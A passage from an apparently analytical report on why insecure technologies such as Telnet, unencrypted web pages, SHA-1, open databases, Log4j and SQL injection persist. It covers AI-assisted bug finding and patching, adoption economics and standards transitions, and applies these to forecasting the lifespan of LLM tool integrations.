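Many of the 800,000 Telnet servers run software other than the flawed GNU Inetutils server, so CPO Magazine is wrong to describe them all as affected. Censys found only 3,130 exposed hosts that matched its search for the flawed server, though the search may have missed some. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability affecting GNU Inetutils Telnetd* (2026) notes that the risk was greatest for systems with Telnet enabled for old or embedded equipment.

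Six days before publication, GreyNoise, a company that uses decoy machines to observe attacks, recorded a sudden drop in Telnet traffic. hrbrmstr and Orbie (2026) report in *2026-01-14* that the decoys had received an average of 914,000 Telnet sessions a day since the start of December. On 14 January, sessions fell from 64,722 in one hour to 22,460 in the next, and then to about 11,000 an hour. The new daily average was about 373,000, which was 59 percent lower.

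Eighteen networks, including those of the internet providers Cox and BT, had each produced more than 50,000 Telnet sessions and then stopped producing any. Traffic from Amazon's cloud service rose by 78 percent. hrbrmstr and Orbie think one or more large North American carriers began to block port 23, which Telnet normally uses. Cloud companies often connect directly to other networks, so their traffic could avoid such a block. The carriers may have had advance warning of the flaw, but hrbrmstr and Orbie say they cannot prove this and that the timing could be a coincidence.

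Terrace Networks, which also measures internet traffic, published results that did not show the same fall. A member of Dataplane, another monitoring project, said in an online discussion started by benjojo (2026) that the project had not seen a "cliff" either. benjojo criticized GreyNoise for not testing its explanation with RIPE Atlas, a worldwide system of measurement devices that can check whether traffic gets through.

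GreyNoise's later figures also fit poorly with a permanent block. Its decoys recorded 806,000 sessions on 28 January, close to the earlier average, and 191,000 two days later. hrbrmstr and Orbie suggest that a carrier might be applying the filter intermittently, or that some scanning campaigns use routes without it. Alternatively, a few large scanning operations may have stopped or begun to avoid GreyNoise's decoys, which would explain why other observers saw no fall. The fall in GreyNoise's data was real, but there is too little evidence to conclude that large carriers caused it.

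Even a confirmed fall in traffic would not show that Telnet servers had disappeared, because scanners can stop while the servers stay online. GreyNoise counts attempts to connect to its decoys, and most of these attempts probably come from scanners and infected devices. Shadowserver connects to other people's machines and counts the Telnet servers that answer. The January figures therefore cannot be added to the exposure series or used to shorten its half-life.

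### Cisco's plan to remove insecure protocols

A manufacturer can prevent new Telnet installations by changing its default settings. Cisco made more of the exposed Telnet devices that Rapid7 identified in 2020 than any other company, and it is now phasing out insecure features across its products. It says that the change is in line with regulations requiring products to be secure by default. Cisco's *Resilient Infrastructure* describes three phases:

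- **Warning:** the device warns an administrator who configures an insecure feature.
- **Restriction:** the device disables the feature unless an administrator deliberately allows it.
- **Removal:** Cisco deletes the feature from later versions of the software.

A product bulletin that Cisco updated in August 2026 describes two changes to IOS XE, an operating system for its routers and switches. Starting with version 17.18.2, IOS XE warns about protocols that send sensitive data without encryption, such as Telnet. Starting with version 26.1.1, it blocks restricted protocols by default, and an administrator must turn on a setting called "system mode insecure" before using one.

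The block applies to new installations and to devices reset to factory settings. If a device already uses an insecure protocol, upgrading to version 26.1.1 automatically turns on the insecure mode. Cisco does this to avoid interrupting service, because a company that manages a hundred switches through Telnet could otherwise lose access to all of them during a routine upgrade.

This exemption makes the new default easier to introduce but leaves existing Telnet connections in place. Owners who never upgrade will not see the warnings. On upgraded devices, Telnet can remain until an administrator turns it off, somebody replaces or resets the device, or Cisco removes the feature. Cisco has not set a removal date but plans to give widely used features more time than rarely used ones.

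## Which insecure technologies were replaced faster?

In 2015, most pages opened in Google's Chrome browser still traveled without encryption. Around 2020, only 1 to 5 percent did. Telnet and unauthenticated email declined much more slowly. But people remember these two, along with telephone tones and SS7, because they lasted, so anyone who studied only these four would overestimate how long insecure technologies persist. A forecast for LLM tool integrations should therefore also include technologies that went out of use sooner and flaws in recent software.

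### Web encryption

A web page sent over HTTP is unencrypted, so anyone along the route can read or alter it. HTTPS encrypts the page and checks that the browser has reached the right site. For this check, the site presents a certificate. A certification authority, which is a company that browsers trust, issues the certificate to confirm that the site's encryption key belongs to its domain name.

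Netscape, an early browser company, offered encrypted web connections by 1995, mainly to make online shopping safe. Most sites did without them for the next twenty years, partly because the certificate they required usually cost money and somebody had to install and renew it by hand. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015, removed both obstacles. Its software places a file with a specified code on the website. The authority checks that the file is there and issues a free certificate, which the software can install and renew automatically.

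Browsers also began to discourage HTTP. In January 2017, Chrome started labeling HTTP pages that asked for passwords or card numbers "Not secure", and in July 2018 it extended the label to all HTTP pages.

| Milestone | Unencrypted web pages | SHA-1 certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw publicly known | By 1995 | February 2005 |
| Replacement available | By 1995 | 2002 |
| Replacement used by the majority | About 2016–2017 | 2015 |
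| Old form refused by default | Only in part, from 2026 | January to May 2017 |
| Last known use | Still in service in 2026 | Unknown outside browsers |

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) puts the HTTPS share of Chrome's page loads at 30 to 45 percent in 2015 and 95 to 99 percent around 2020. The half-life of unencrypted page loads was therefore about 10 to 17 months, compared with three to six years for Telnet. Part of the difference arises because the HTTPS figure counts page loads. When one very large site switches to HTTPS, millions of page loads change at once, while thousands of abandoned sites hardly affect the total. The email figures count domains, which makes email look slower by comparison.

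After 2020 the decline nearly stopped. In 2025 the unencrypted share was still about 5 percent on Windows and 16 percent on Linux. Even with a half-life of 17 months, a share of 5 percent in 2020 would have fallen below half a percent by then.

Most of the remaining HTTP use was on private networks. Many home routers use the same address, 192.168.0.1, for their settings pages, and no certificate authority can issue a certificate for that address because nobody owns it. Without private sites, the HTTPS share rises to 98 percent on Windows and nearly 97 percent on Linux. Private pages are less dangerous than public ones because an attacker can exploit them only from the same local network.

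Some of the remaining public sites had been neglected. Thompson and colleagues contacted companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic and found that switching was often not especially hard but had received no attention. Many used HTTP only to redirect visitors immediately to an HTTPS page. Visitors never saw a warning because the redirect finished before the browser could display one, but an attacker could still use that insecure step to send them elsewhere.

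By 21 October 2026, Chrome was asking all users for permission before it opened an insecure connection to a public site. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton et al., 2026) explains that people overlook the "Not secure" label, and that it appears only after the connection has exposed their data. Google could take this step because so little HTTP was left. In an earlier trial, the median user saw less than one warning a week. Chrome still exempts private sites, doesn't repeat the warning for sites that a person visits regularly, and lets users turn it off.

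### SSL 3.0 and SHA-1 certificates

Browser makers moved faster against two older parts of web encryption. The first was SSL 3.0, a 1996 protocol for encrypting connections. Its successor, TLS, appeared in 1999, but browsers kept accepting SSL 3.0 so they could connect to old servers. In October 2014, Google researchers published POODLE, an attack in which someone on the network makes a browser fall back to SSL 3.0 and then recovers small pieces of the encrypted data, such as the cookie that keeps a user logged in. Firefox dropped SSL 3.0 that December, and Chrome followed in January 2015.

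These browsers stopped accepting SSL 3.0 about three months after the attack, but more than 15 years after its replacement appeared. By the time of the attack, only about 0.3 percent of Firefox's encrypted connections used it, so dropping support inconvenienced few people.

SHA-1, a method for computing a short fingerprint of a file, was harder to remove because many sites still depended on it. Certification authorities signed the fingerprint of each certificate, so an attacker who could create two certificates with the same fingerprint could get the harmless one signed and use the signature on the forged one. In 2005, researchers announced that this kind of attack was easier than it should have been. A stronger family of methods, SHA-2, was already a US standard by then. The certification authorities agreed to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates for public websites from January 2016, and the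 main browsers rejected them during the first half of 2017. In February 2017, researchers at Google and a Dutch institute produced the first two files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint.

The change took 12 years from the first warning, but the browsers finished their part at about the time the attack became practical. Certificates also expire after a few years at most, so site owners had to get new ones anyway, whereas Telnet on an old camera has no expiry date.

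The deadline was harder to meet outside the browser. In early 2016, the payment company Worldpay needed an exception to obtain new SHA-1 certificates because about 10,000 of its payment terminals could not use newer certificates. Unlike a browser that updates itself, a card terminal in a shop needs somebody to update or replace it.

### Databases without a password

An open database is the closest precedent for an LLM tool server that requires no credentials. Both accept requests from anyone who can reach them, and their owners can fix this without asking another company to change anything.

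MongoDB stores an application's records, and Elasticsearch lets users search large collections of text. Early versions of both let developers start work without setting a password, and accepted connections from other machines unless the developer restricted them. These defaults did little harm on a laptop behind a home router, but they let strangers read or delete all the data on a rented server with a public address.

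In early 2017, attackers hijacked more than 33,000 MongoDB databases, according to SecurityWeek. They wiped the data and left notes demanding payment for its return. Similar attacks on Elasticsearch began in January.

Since version 3.6, released in late 2017, MongoDB has by default accepted connections only from the machine it runs on, as some of its Linux packages had done since 2014. It still does not require a password by default. Elasticsearch restricted outside connections in 2015, but password protection was a paid feature until 2019. Since version 8, released in February 2022, Elasticsearch has turned on passwords and encryption when it first starts.

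| Date | MongoDB servers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | More than 33,000 hijacked | SecurityWeek |
| Early 2026 | More than 200,000 visible from the internet, of which 3,100 had no access control | Flare, a security company |

About 1.5 percent of the visible servers were open to anyone in 2026. If at least 33,000 were open in 2017, the number fell by more than 90 percent in nine years, which gives a half-life of 2.7 years or less. This estimate is rough, because the 2017 figure is a count of victims and the 2026 figure comes from a scan. The new default probably contributed to the decline, but so did the attacks, which prompted many owners to close their servers.

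The decline may also have ended. Security Affairs' *The Hidden Ransomware Economy Running on Exposed Databases* reports on a census of several kinds of database. New exposed systems appeared faster than old ones disappeared. Researchers saw 31 databases with ransom notes in 2021 and about sixteen times as many in 2023. The count for 2026 had passed the 2025 total by mid-May. The low figure for 2021 suggests that the researchers' coverage improved later, so the growth is probably overstated.

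The census found ransom notes on 3,525 of 3,532 exposed MongoDB systems, or almost 100 percent. *Hackers exploit unsecured MongoDB instances to wipe data and demand ransom* (Paganini, 2026) reports a lower share from Flare, which counted 1,416 compromised servers out of 3,100, or 46 percent. Even the lower share is high for an attack that was famous nine years earlier.

A developer can still create a new open server even when the default is safe. If an application and its database run on different machines, the developer has to let the database accept outside connections. The developer can easily open the database to the whole internet by mistake and forget to require a password, which is a separate setting. Flare's *MongoDB Ransom Isn’t Back* describes automated scripts that search the internet for such servers, so an attacker can find one without knowing anything about its owner.

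### Log4Shell

In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j. Many Java programs use this free component to record events. The flaw was another case of software treating content as a command, because Log4j acted on special instructions in the text it recorded. If an attacker typed such an instruction into a login form and the program recorded the attempt, Log4j could contact the attacker's server and run code from it.

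Log4j's developers released a first fix within days and corrected its remaining problems by the end of the month. Companies could install the fix without agreement from other companies, often by changing a version number. Even so, developers kept downloading the vulnerable versions.

| Period | Share of Log4j downloads that were vulnerable | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Nearly half | ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable* |
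| About a year after disclosure | One in four | Cloud Wars |
| 2025 | 13 percent | Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) |

The vulnerable share of Log4j downloads halved in roughly the first year and then took about three years to halve again. Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025* (2025) reports that 40 million of that year's 300 million downloads were vulnerable.

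Downloads are an imperfect measure, because an automated system may fetch the same file every time it rebuilds a program, but a different measure gives a similar result. According to ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*, Contrast Security monitored running Java applications in late 2024 and found vulnerable versions of Log4j in 12 percent of them. The share of affected organizations can be much higher, because a single missed application leaves a company exposed. In a study about a year after disclosure, Tenable found that share to be 72 percent.

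ITPro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on* explains that many developers get Log4j only because another component they chose includes it, so nobody in the company feels responsible for updating it. Security tools may detect the old version, but their warnings compete with many others. The same could happen with a tool server that a developer installs as part of a larger AI application.

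### SQL injection

SQL injection has lasted for a different reason. Developers have known about it since at least 1998 and know how to prevent it, but they keep writing new programs that contain it.

The attack works only if a website sends its own command and a visitor's text to the database as one string. With a parameterized query, the website first sends the command with an empty slot for, say, a customer's name, and then sends the name separately. The database has already parsed the command by then, so it treats anything in the slot as a name. LLMs have no equivalent slot for the text of an email or a web page.

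Anthropic (2026) lists flaws that its Claude models found in open-source software, including new SQL injection flaws in Ghost, a publishing platform; DHIS2, a health information system; and OpenMeter, which measures customers' use of a service. Ghost first appeared in 2013 and OpenMeter in 2023, so their developers wrote the vulnerable code long after the remedy was well known. The flaw in Ghost let anyone read a site's database without logging in.

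The DHIS2 flaw shows how a developer can make the mistake despite knowing the remedy. It involved a database column name, and parameterized queries normally accept values but not column names. The developer has to check the name against a list of permitted names or safely quote it as an identifier, and can forget to.

This kind of flaw has no useful half-life, because repairing old programs does not stop developers from adding it to new ones. AI-written code does not seem to solve the problem either. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* found that code from language models was about as likely to contain vulnerabilities as code from human developers. If that is still true of newer models, faster programming will also produce more flaws.

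### Does AI speed up repair?

AI has made some repairs much faster. Through 2025, Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs in Firefox each month, according to figures that Willison gives. In April 2026 it fixed 423, more than in all of 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, with finding 271 of the bugs fixed in a single release. Mozilla rated 180 of those 271 as highly severe. One bug that Mozilla's AI tools found had been in the browser for 20 years.

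More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's repairs, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. Large software vendors have also sped up their patching. Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies have paid staff, and Mozilla had built a system that reproduced each bug, removed duplicates and tracked the fix.

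Flaws found by AI are piling up in the many open-source projects that have only a few people maintaining the code. The figures for May come from a post on the security mailing list Openwall (2026) that quotes Anthropic's public dashboard, and the later figures come from the dashboard itself.

| Flaws found by Anthropic's models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
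| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of unpatched reports tripled. Some of the unpatched reports are not real flaws, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an outside check. The dates are also not perfectly comparable, because the November totals leave out duplicates that earlier totals included (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

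*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a bleaker count of 37,966 findings and only 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, the list of individual findings behind the dashboard. Between early September and early November, Anthropic's total findings rose by nearly 12,000, while the number marked as fixed in the ledger rose by 15.

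That comparison overstates how slowly maintainers work. Most of the 37,966 are candidates that no maintainer has received, and Anthropic says human review limits how many it can report. The figure of 15 new fixes is also doubtful. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted in September that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. By November the dashboard's total had risen by 208. A finding's details appear in the ledger only after a waiting period, which may explain part of the gap. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of numbers, also concludes that only part of VulnCheck's criticism is valid. Reports are arriving faster than fixes by either count.

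Data from curl, a program for transferring files that runs in billions of installations, show where the time goes. On 5 November 2026, the project received 45 reports of vulnerabilities from an Anthropic scanning service that it had asked to join. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what the maintainers decided:

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
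| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The patch proposed in the completely wrong report would have created the vulnerability the report described. Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem of some kind, and only 11 of those were still waiting for a fix by 18 November. Some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix.

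In the October slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that the fix is usually quick once the maintainers have confirmed the problem. A tool that only writes patches therefore leaves much of the work undone. Later that month, curl was receiving about ten new reports a day. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the project would handle low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more people could help. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws before a fix is out, which Stenberg accepts because the maintainers are close to their limit.

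AI-written patches can also be wrong in ways that are hard to see. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both of which now have successors, on six difficult flaws. After excluding attempts in which a model had looked for the real patch, the researchers classified 6,080:

- 26.0 percent fixed the flaw cleanly.
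- 20.1 percent fixed it but changed something else that the program did.
- 53.9 percent left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both.

When the models received carefully checked guidance, the share of clean fixes rose only to 31 percent. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw blocked the known route to the dangerous code but left the code in place. In one case, where user input reached a component that could run commands, the models often filtered out certain characters instead of switching to a restricted component that could not run commands. The six cases were chosen to be hard, and cost and tools were limited. Both probably lowered the success rate, so the result is weak evidence about routine repairs.

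Retiring an insecure pattern usually means migrating old systems, and AI can also help with that. In August 2024, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the company's coding assistant had cut the average time for upgrading an internal Java application from about 50 developer-days to a few hours. Amazon owned the applications and could decide by itself to upgrade them. An assistant could rewrite a mobile operator's software just as quickly, but the operator would still need SS7 until its roaming partners stopped using it.

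A faster fix doesn't protect users who don't install it. An AI system called Zast AI found a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a framework for building Java websites. Hackread's *Patch Now* reports that 98 percent of Struts downloads were of versions its developers no longer supported, and that vulnerable versions were downloaded more than 387,000 times in one week.

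## Which economic and standards conditions set the pace?

Owners often keep a system they know to be insecure because they would lose more than they would gain by replacing it. An attack may harm someone other than the owner, the replacement may do little until others adopt it, and removing the old system can break things that work. In the cases so far, adoption stalled where an owner gained little by switching alone and nobody could make the others switch.

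### Why keeping an insecure system can be rational

Anderson (2001) argues in *Why Information Security is Hard* that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. Security failures are likely when the party that could protect a system doesn't suffer if it fails. In early 2000, attackers used hijacked computers to flood well-known websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian observed that people might pay $100 for software to protect their own computers, but hardly $1 to stop those computers from attacking Amazon or Microsoft.

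Economists call such a side effect on outsiders an externality. According to *Information Security Economics*, Camp and Wolfram in 2000 compared insecure computers to air pollution. Someone who connects an insecure computer to the internet, like someone who burns coal, does not bear the full cost. The cameras in the Mirai botnet fit this description, and so do leased Global Titles. An operator that leased them out collected the rent, while the people its tenants tracked could be customers of any network in the world.

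Sellers have their own reasons to neglect security. Anderson notes that a product with many users attracts more users, so the first company to build a large base is hard to displace. This makes it rational to follow the motto "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Sellers also need outside developers to work with a new platform, and strict security would make that harder. The databases that started without a password are an example.

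Buyers cannot easily correct this, because they can't tell a secure product from an insecure one. Anderson borrows an example from the used-car market. Suppose half the cars on sale are worth $3,000 and half $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer $2,000, the owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and soon only bad cars are left. A manufacturer that spends more on securing a camera has the same difficulty charging more for it.

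Once a product has an installed base, the order in which owners switch also matters. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, showed that when users must switch gradually, the first to do so suffer most from being temporarily incompatible with everyone else. This can cause "excess inertia", in which users stay with an old standard although they would be better off with the new one. A market can also move too readily, because users who switch may ignore the loss to those left with old equipment. Worldpay's payment terminals were among the equipment left behind when the web abandoned SHA-1.

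### A threshold model

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, modeled an owner who adopts a security technology only when its benefit exceeds its cost, and whose benefit grows as others adopt. In a simple version of their model, an owner adopts when

b₀ + b₁x + p > c

where

- x is the share of owners that has already adopted;
- b₀ is the benefit an owner gains alone;
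- b₁ is the additional benefit when everybody else has adopted;
- p is the penalty for staying with the old system, which an adopter avoids;
- c is the cost of switching.

Pharmacies and clinics that exchange prescriptions by fax are one example. The table gives an owner's net gain from switching if b₀ is 2, b₁ is 10 and c is 5, in thousands of dollars.

| Share that has adopted | Net gain with no penalty | Net gain with a penalty of 3 |
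|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3 | 0 |
| 10% | −2 | 1 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 |
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 100% | 7 | 10 |

Without a penalty, adoption sustains itself only above 30 percent, where each new adopter makes switching more attractive to the rest. Below that share, owners who have switched would do better to go back, and adoption falls to zero. With a penalty of 3, the first owner is indifferent to switching, so adoption can start from zero, but guaranteeing a start takes a slightly higher penalty.

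Each owner would gain 7 if all of them switched, but none has a reason to go first. *Building a Sovereign Benchmark* (2026), which models adoption by financial institutions, attributes the shortfall to adopters counting the benefit they receive from others but not the equal benefit they give them. In the fax example, the total gain per owner in the network is x(2 + 10x − 5), or 10x² − 3x, which starts to rise when x passes 15 percent. Between 15 and 30 percent, one more adopter would therefore benefit the group but lose by switching.

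A regulator could get past the threshold by imposing a penalty until more than 30 percent of owners have switched, since *Building a Sovereign Benchmark* finds that temporary support can be enough to launch a network. It could also order just over 30 percent of owners to switch and let the others follow. Ozment and Schechter call this a partial mandate, and it fails if it covers too few owners. For example, card companies required online merchants to use HTTPS, but in 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 certificates, compared with 40 million registered names in .com alone.

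Designers can instead raise b₀, the benefit of adopting alone. SSH spread because an organization that replaced Telnet on its own machines got nearly the full benefit at once. Fax machines also spread this way, as companies first bought them to connect their own offices. Lowering the cost, c, also works. In the example, adoption starts without a penalty if c falls below 2. Let's Encrypt similarly cut the cost of web encryption.

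Authentication is harder to start than other protections because, as with email, a pharmacy that refuses unsigned messages loses honest senders too, and one that accepts them gains little protection. Suppose that refusing costs an adopter 4 when nobody else has switched, and that this cost falls steadily to zero as the others do. The condition without a penalty becomes

2 + 10x > 5 + 4(1 − x)

The threshold rises from 30 to 50 percent, and the penalty needed to start from zero rises from 3 to 7. To counter this, Ozment and Schechter propose a trustworthy public record of which senders have adopted signing, so that receivers can refuse unsigned messages from those senders only. A DMARC policy of "reject" does roughly this for email.

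### What the model leaves out

The model treats all owners alike, but their costs and influence vary. Ozment and Schechter cite evidence that larger banks adopted cash machines sooner than smaller ones. If a few owners have low costs, they may switch early and adoption may then stall, as HTTPS adoption did among merchants. The model also gives every adopter the same weight, although Gmail's decision to require authentication affected far more senders than a small provider's would have.

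Owners in the model respond only to what others have already done, but in real markets they also act on what they expect others to do. Farrell and Saloner (1984), in *Standardization, Compatibility and Innovation*, found that firms with identical preferences and complete information do not get trapped in an inferior standard. The trap appears when firms are unsure about one another. A believable announcement that large firms will switch might therefore partly substitute for a penalty.

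The model also omits two things that matter for a forecast. It has no time scale, so it can show whether adoption will sustain itself but not how many years that will take. It also has no long tail of holdouts, because everybody switches above 30 percent.

Nobody can measure the benefits and costs well enough to predict where the threshold lies, either. Ozment and Schechter applied their model to DNSSEC, which lets a computer check that an answer from the DNS is genuine. They expected government mandates, subsidized software and links with other security tools to bring widespread adoption among those who would benefit, though they were unsure how quickly. Twenty years later, *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) put adoption in single digits. *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals* (Misell, Steurer and colleagues) gives DNSSEC's age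 as more than 30 years. The model can easily explain this failure, but it could have explained widespread adoption equally well.

### What standards bodies learned

The Internet Architecture Board, a senior technical body of the IETF, has compared past protocols that spread with others that did not (Thaler and Aboba, 2008, *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, RFC 5218). The most important conditions for early success were that a protocol met a real need and that owners could deploy it gradually, with early adopters benefiting before the rest of the internet took part. Adoption was easiest when the people who did the work also received the benefit.

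SSH met these conditions. Its main rivals required an organization to set up a key server or distribute keys in advance, while SSH needed only a program at each end. On a first connection, it let users accept a server's key without proof that the key was genuine. Experts criticized this shortcut, but users liked it, and it made SSH easy to install.

Thaler and Aboba also found that security had little effect on early success. Attackers often ignore a protocol until it has enough users to be worth attacking. The web, for example, spread before it had any way to protect card numbers. A protocol can therefore acquire a large installed base before its flaws do much harm, and by then the flaws are expensive to remove.

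RFC 8170 deals with removal. Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, recommends that a transition plan cover six things:

- what owners already have in use;
- what each party gains or loses by switching;
- the phases of the change and the criteria for moving between them;
- how to measure progress;
- what to do if the change fails;
- how to inform everyone affected.

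The old version can be retired on a fixed date, as analog television was in the United States in June 2009, or when its use falls below a stated level. A small network can switch completely in one day. Bucknall and colleagues recount that ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, did this on 1 January 1983, when it permanently disabled its old protocol and relied on TCP/IP alone. Thaler considers this impractical when there are many independent owners, because they need a period in which both versions work.

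Two of Thaler's cases show how incentives affect that period, although neither replaced an insecure pattern. ECN, a method for reporting network congestion, needed support from both ends of a connection and the equipment between them. Early attempts crashed some home routers, and deployment stalled. In the late 2000s, Linux and Windows servers began to accept ECN by default when another computer requested it, which carried almost no risk for the server's owner. Support among the million most popular web servers rose from near zero in 2008 to 65 percent in late 2014.

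IPv6 spread more slowly because most owners of older IPv4 equipment gained nothing from switching. Engineers found ways to share scarce IPv4 addresses, which reduced the pressure to switch, much as firewalls did for SS7. Tax incentives and government mandates had little effect. Deployment grew significantly only some years after several regions had run out of new IPv4 addresses. Large competing companies helped by switching on IPv6 together, so that none risked losing customers to the others if something broke. Bucknall and colleagues report that about half of internet users now have IPv6, 28 years after it became a standard.

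### How backward compatibility preserves a flaw

Backward compatibility helps a new standard spread because each owner can switch when convenient without losing contact with the rest. In the threshold model, an adopter that still accepts the old form avoids the loss from cutting others off. But the owners who have not switched also lose nothing, so they have less reason to switch.

The adopter also remains exposed while both protocols run. Thaler warns that running two protocols doubles the ways an attacker can get in. The attacker can choose the weaker protocol or, as in POODLE, make the other side fall back to it. A long overlap gives people time to install more of the old protocol, as camera makers did with Telnet.

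*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) explains how tolerated errors become permanent. Early internet engineers advised programmers to be strict in what they sent and tolerant in what they accepted. This let imperfect programs work together, but their errors could become part of the standard in practice. For instance, some web servers dropped an encrypted connection if the opening message ended with an empty field. These servers were so common that the makers of other programs had to arrange their messages to avoid the error.

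Thomson and Schinazi describe two stable outcomes. If most programs reject faulty messages, a new program must follow the rules to work at all, but if most accept them, a new program must accept them too. The first programs to use a protocol therefore have a lasting influence on how strict it will be. Thomson and Schinazi advise correcting errors instead of tolerating them, but this works only where owners can update their software, which excludes many of the devices that still run Telnet.

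MCP already has a fallback of this kind. Bucknall and colleagues describe an early method that AI applications used to register themselves with tool servers. They cite a study in which 96.6 percent of the tested servers had a flaw in this method. The November 2025 version of MCP introduced a different method but kept the old one for compatibility.

### Comparing the cases

The table shows how these conditions apply to the ten cases. The last column counts years from when the flaw became public. "Small" and "large" are qualitative judgments.

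| Case | Who must act | Who bears the loss | Benefit of switching alone | Gatekeeper | Equipment lifetime | Years after the flaw became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone tones | AT&T and independent companies | Telephone companies | Small for one exchange | AT&T | Long | Replacement 15; majority about 24; last known use 45 |
| SS7 | More than 1,000 operators | Subscribers | Small | None worldwide | Long | Replacement 2; no majority after 18 |
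| Unauthenticated email | Millions of domain owners | Recipients and impersonated companies | Small | Large email providers, since 2022 | No fixed limit | Replacement 30; no majority after 44 |
| Telnet | Owners of up to millions of devices | Owners and targets of botnets | Large | Internet providers, in part | Long | Replacement 2; majority by 23; in use after 33 |
| Unencrypted web pages | Millions of site owners | Visitors | Large | Browser makers | No fixed limit | Replacement 0; majority about 21; in use after 31 |
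| SSL 3.0 | A few browser makers | Browser users | Large | Browser makers | Short; browsers update themselves | Majority had already moved; refused after 3 months |
| SHA-1 certificates | Browser makers, certification authorities and sites | Visitors | Small for one site | Browser makers | A few years at most | Replacement already available; majority 10; refused after 12 |
| Open databases | Owners of many thousands of servers | Owners and people in the records | Large | None | No fixed limit | In use 9 years after the mass attacks |
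| Log4Shell | Developers of many Java programs | Owners and their customers | Large | None | Until the next update | Fix within days; majority of downloads safe in about a month; 13% vulnerable after about 4 |
| SQL injection | All developers who use databases | Owners and their customers | Large | None | Life of the program | In new code after 28 |

The table best supports the explanation that insecure patterns persist when owners gain little by switching alone and nobody can coordinate a joint switch. SS7 and email are the two cases in which a replacement exists but has not reached a majority. In both, owners gained little by acting alone, and for most of the period nobody could compel the rest to switch. Replacing telephone tones or SHA-1 certificates also offered little to a single adopter. For example, a site with a newer certificate was still open to forgery as long as browsers accepted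 SHA-1. Both replacements nevertheless reached a majority, because AT&T controlled most of the telephone network and browser makers could refuse old certificates.

Even when switching brings a large benefit, it can be slow, and the old form can persist. Most Log4j downloads were safe within about a month, but web encryption took two decades to reach a majority because certificates were costly and awkward to install. Telnet, open databases and vulnerable copies of Log4j are all still in use.

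Browser makers stopped accepting SSL 3.0 and SHA-1 entirely, which suggests that a gatekeeper can finish a transition. But few connections still used SSL 3.0 by then, which may have made it possible to drop.

The number of owners only partly explains the pace of replacement. SS7 has far fewer owners than the web, yet its replacement has spread less. Long-lived equipment helps explain the last telephone tones and the remaining Telnet devices, but some databases remain open even where no old hardware is involved.

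The table only weakly supports the idea that patterns last because the loss falls on others. Telephone companies bore the cost of blue boxes themselves and still took 15 years to introduce a replacement. Visitors bore most of the risk from unencrypted pages, and most sites eventually changed. The size of the loss probably matters as much as who bears it, but comparable figures are not available for all ten cases.

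Ten cases are too few to establish which condition causes a pattern to last. Even if each of the five conditions had only two possible values, there would be 32 combinations, and ten cases can cover at most ten. Some conditions also occur together. For example, browser makers are the strongest gatekeepers in the table and also control software that updates itself, so the two effects cannot be separated in their cases. The same few companies appear in three rows, so those rows are not fully independent.

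The selection of cases is also biased toward patterns that lasted. Including the faster cases reduces this bias, but patterns that disappeared without attracting attention are still missing. In addition, several cases are unfinished.

Bucknall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from HTTPS, IPv6, DNSSEC and RPKI (a system for checking internet traffic routes), blaming slow adoption on coordination problems and high initial costs. Their cases have the same weakness, and one of them is also in the table. Even for HTTPS, which has some of the best data, the adoption figures cannot show how much each cause contributed, because free certificates, the deadline for US federal websites to support HTTPS and Chrome's first warnings all came within 14 months.

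## Does liability shorten the life of insecure technology?

Making one party pay for fraud can speed up the replacement of an insecure technology, but the old technology does not disappear quickly. In October 2015, the payment card networks shifted the cost of counterfeit card fraud in US shops to whichever party had not adopted chip technology. The share of storefronts accepting chip cards roughly quadrupled within a year, yet some cards will carry a magnetic stripe until about 2033. New European laws make manufacturers responsible for insecure software, but they exempt much of the free software that connects language models to tools.

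### The American switch to chip cards

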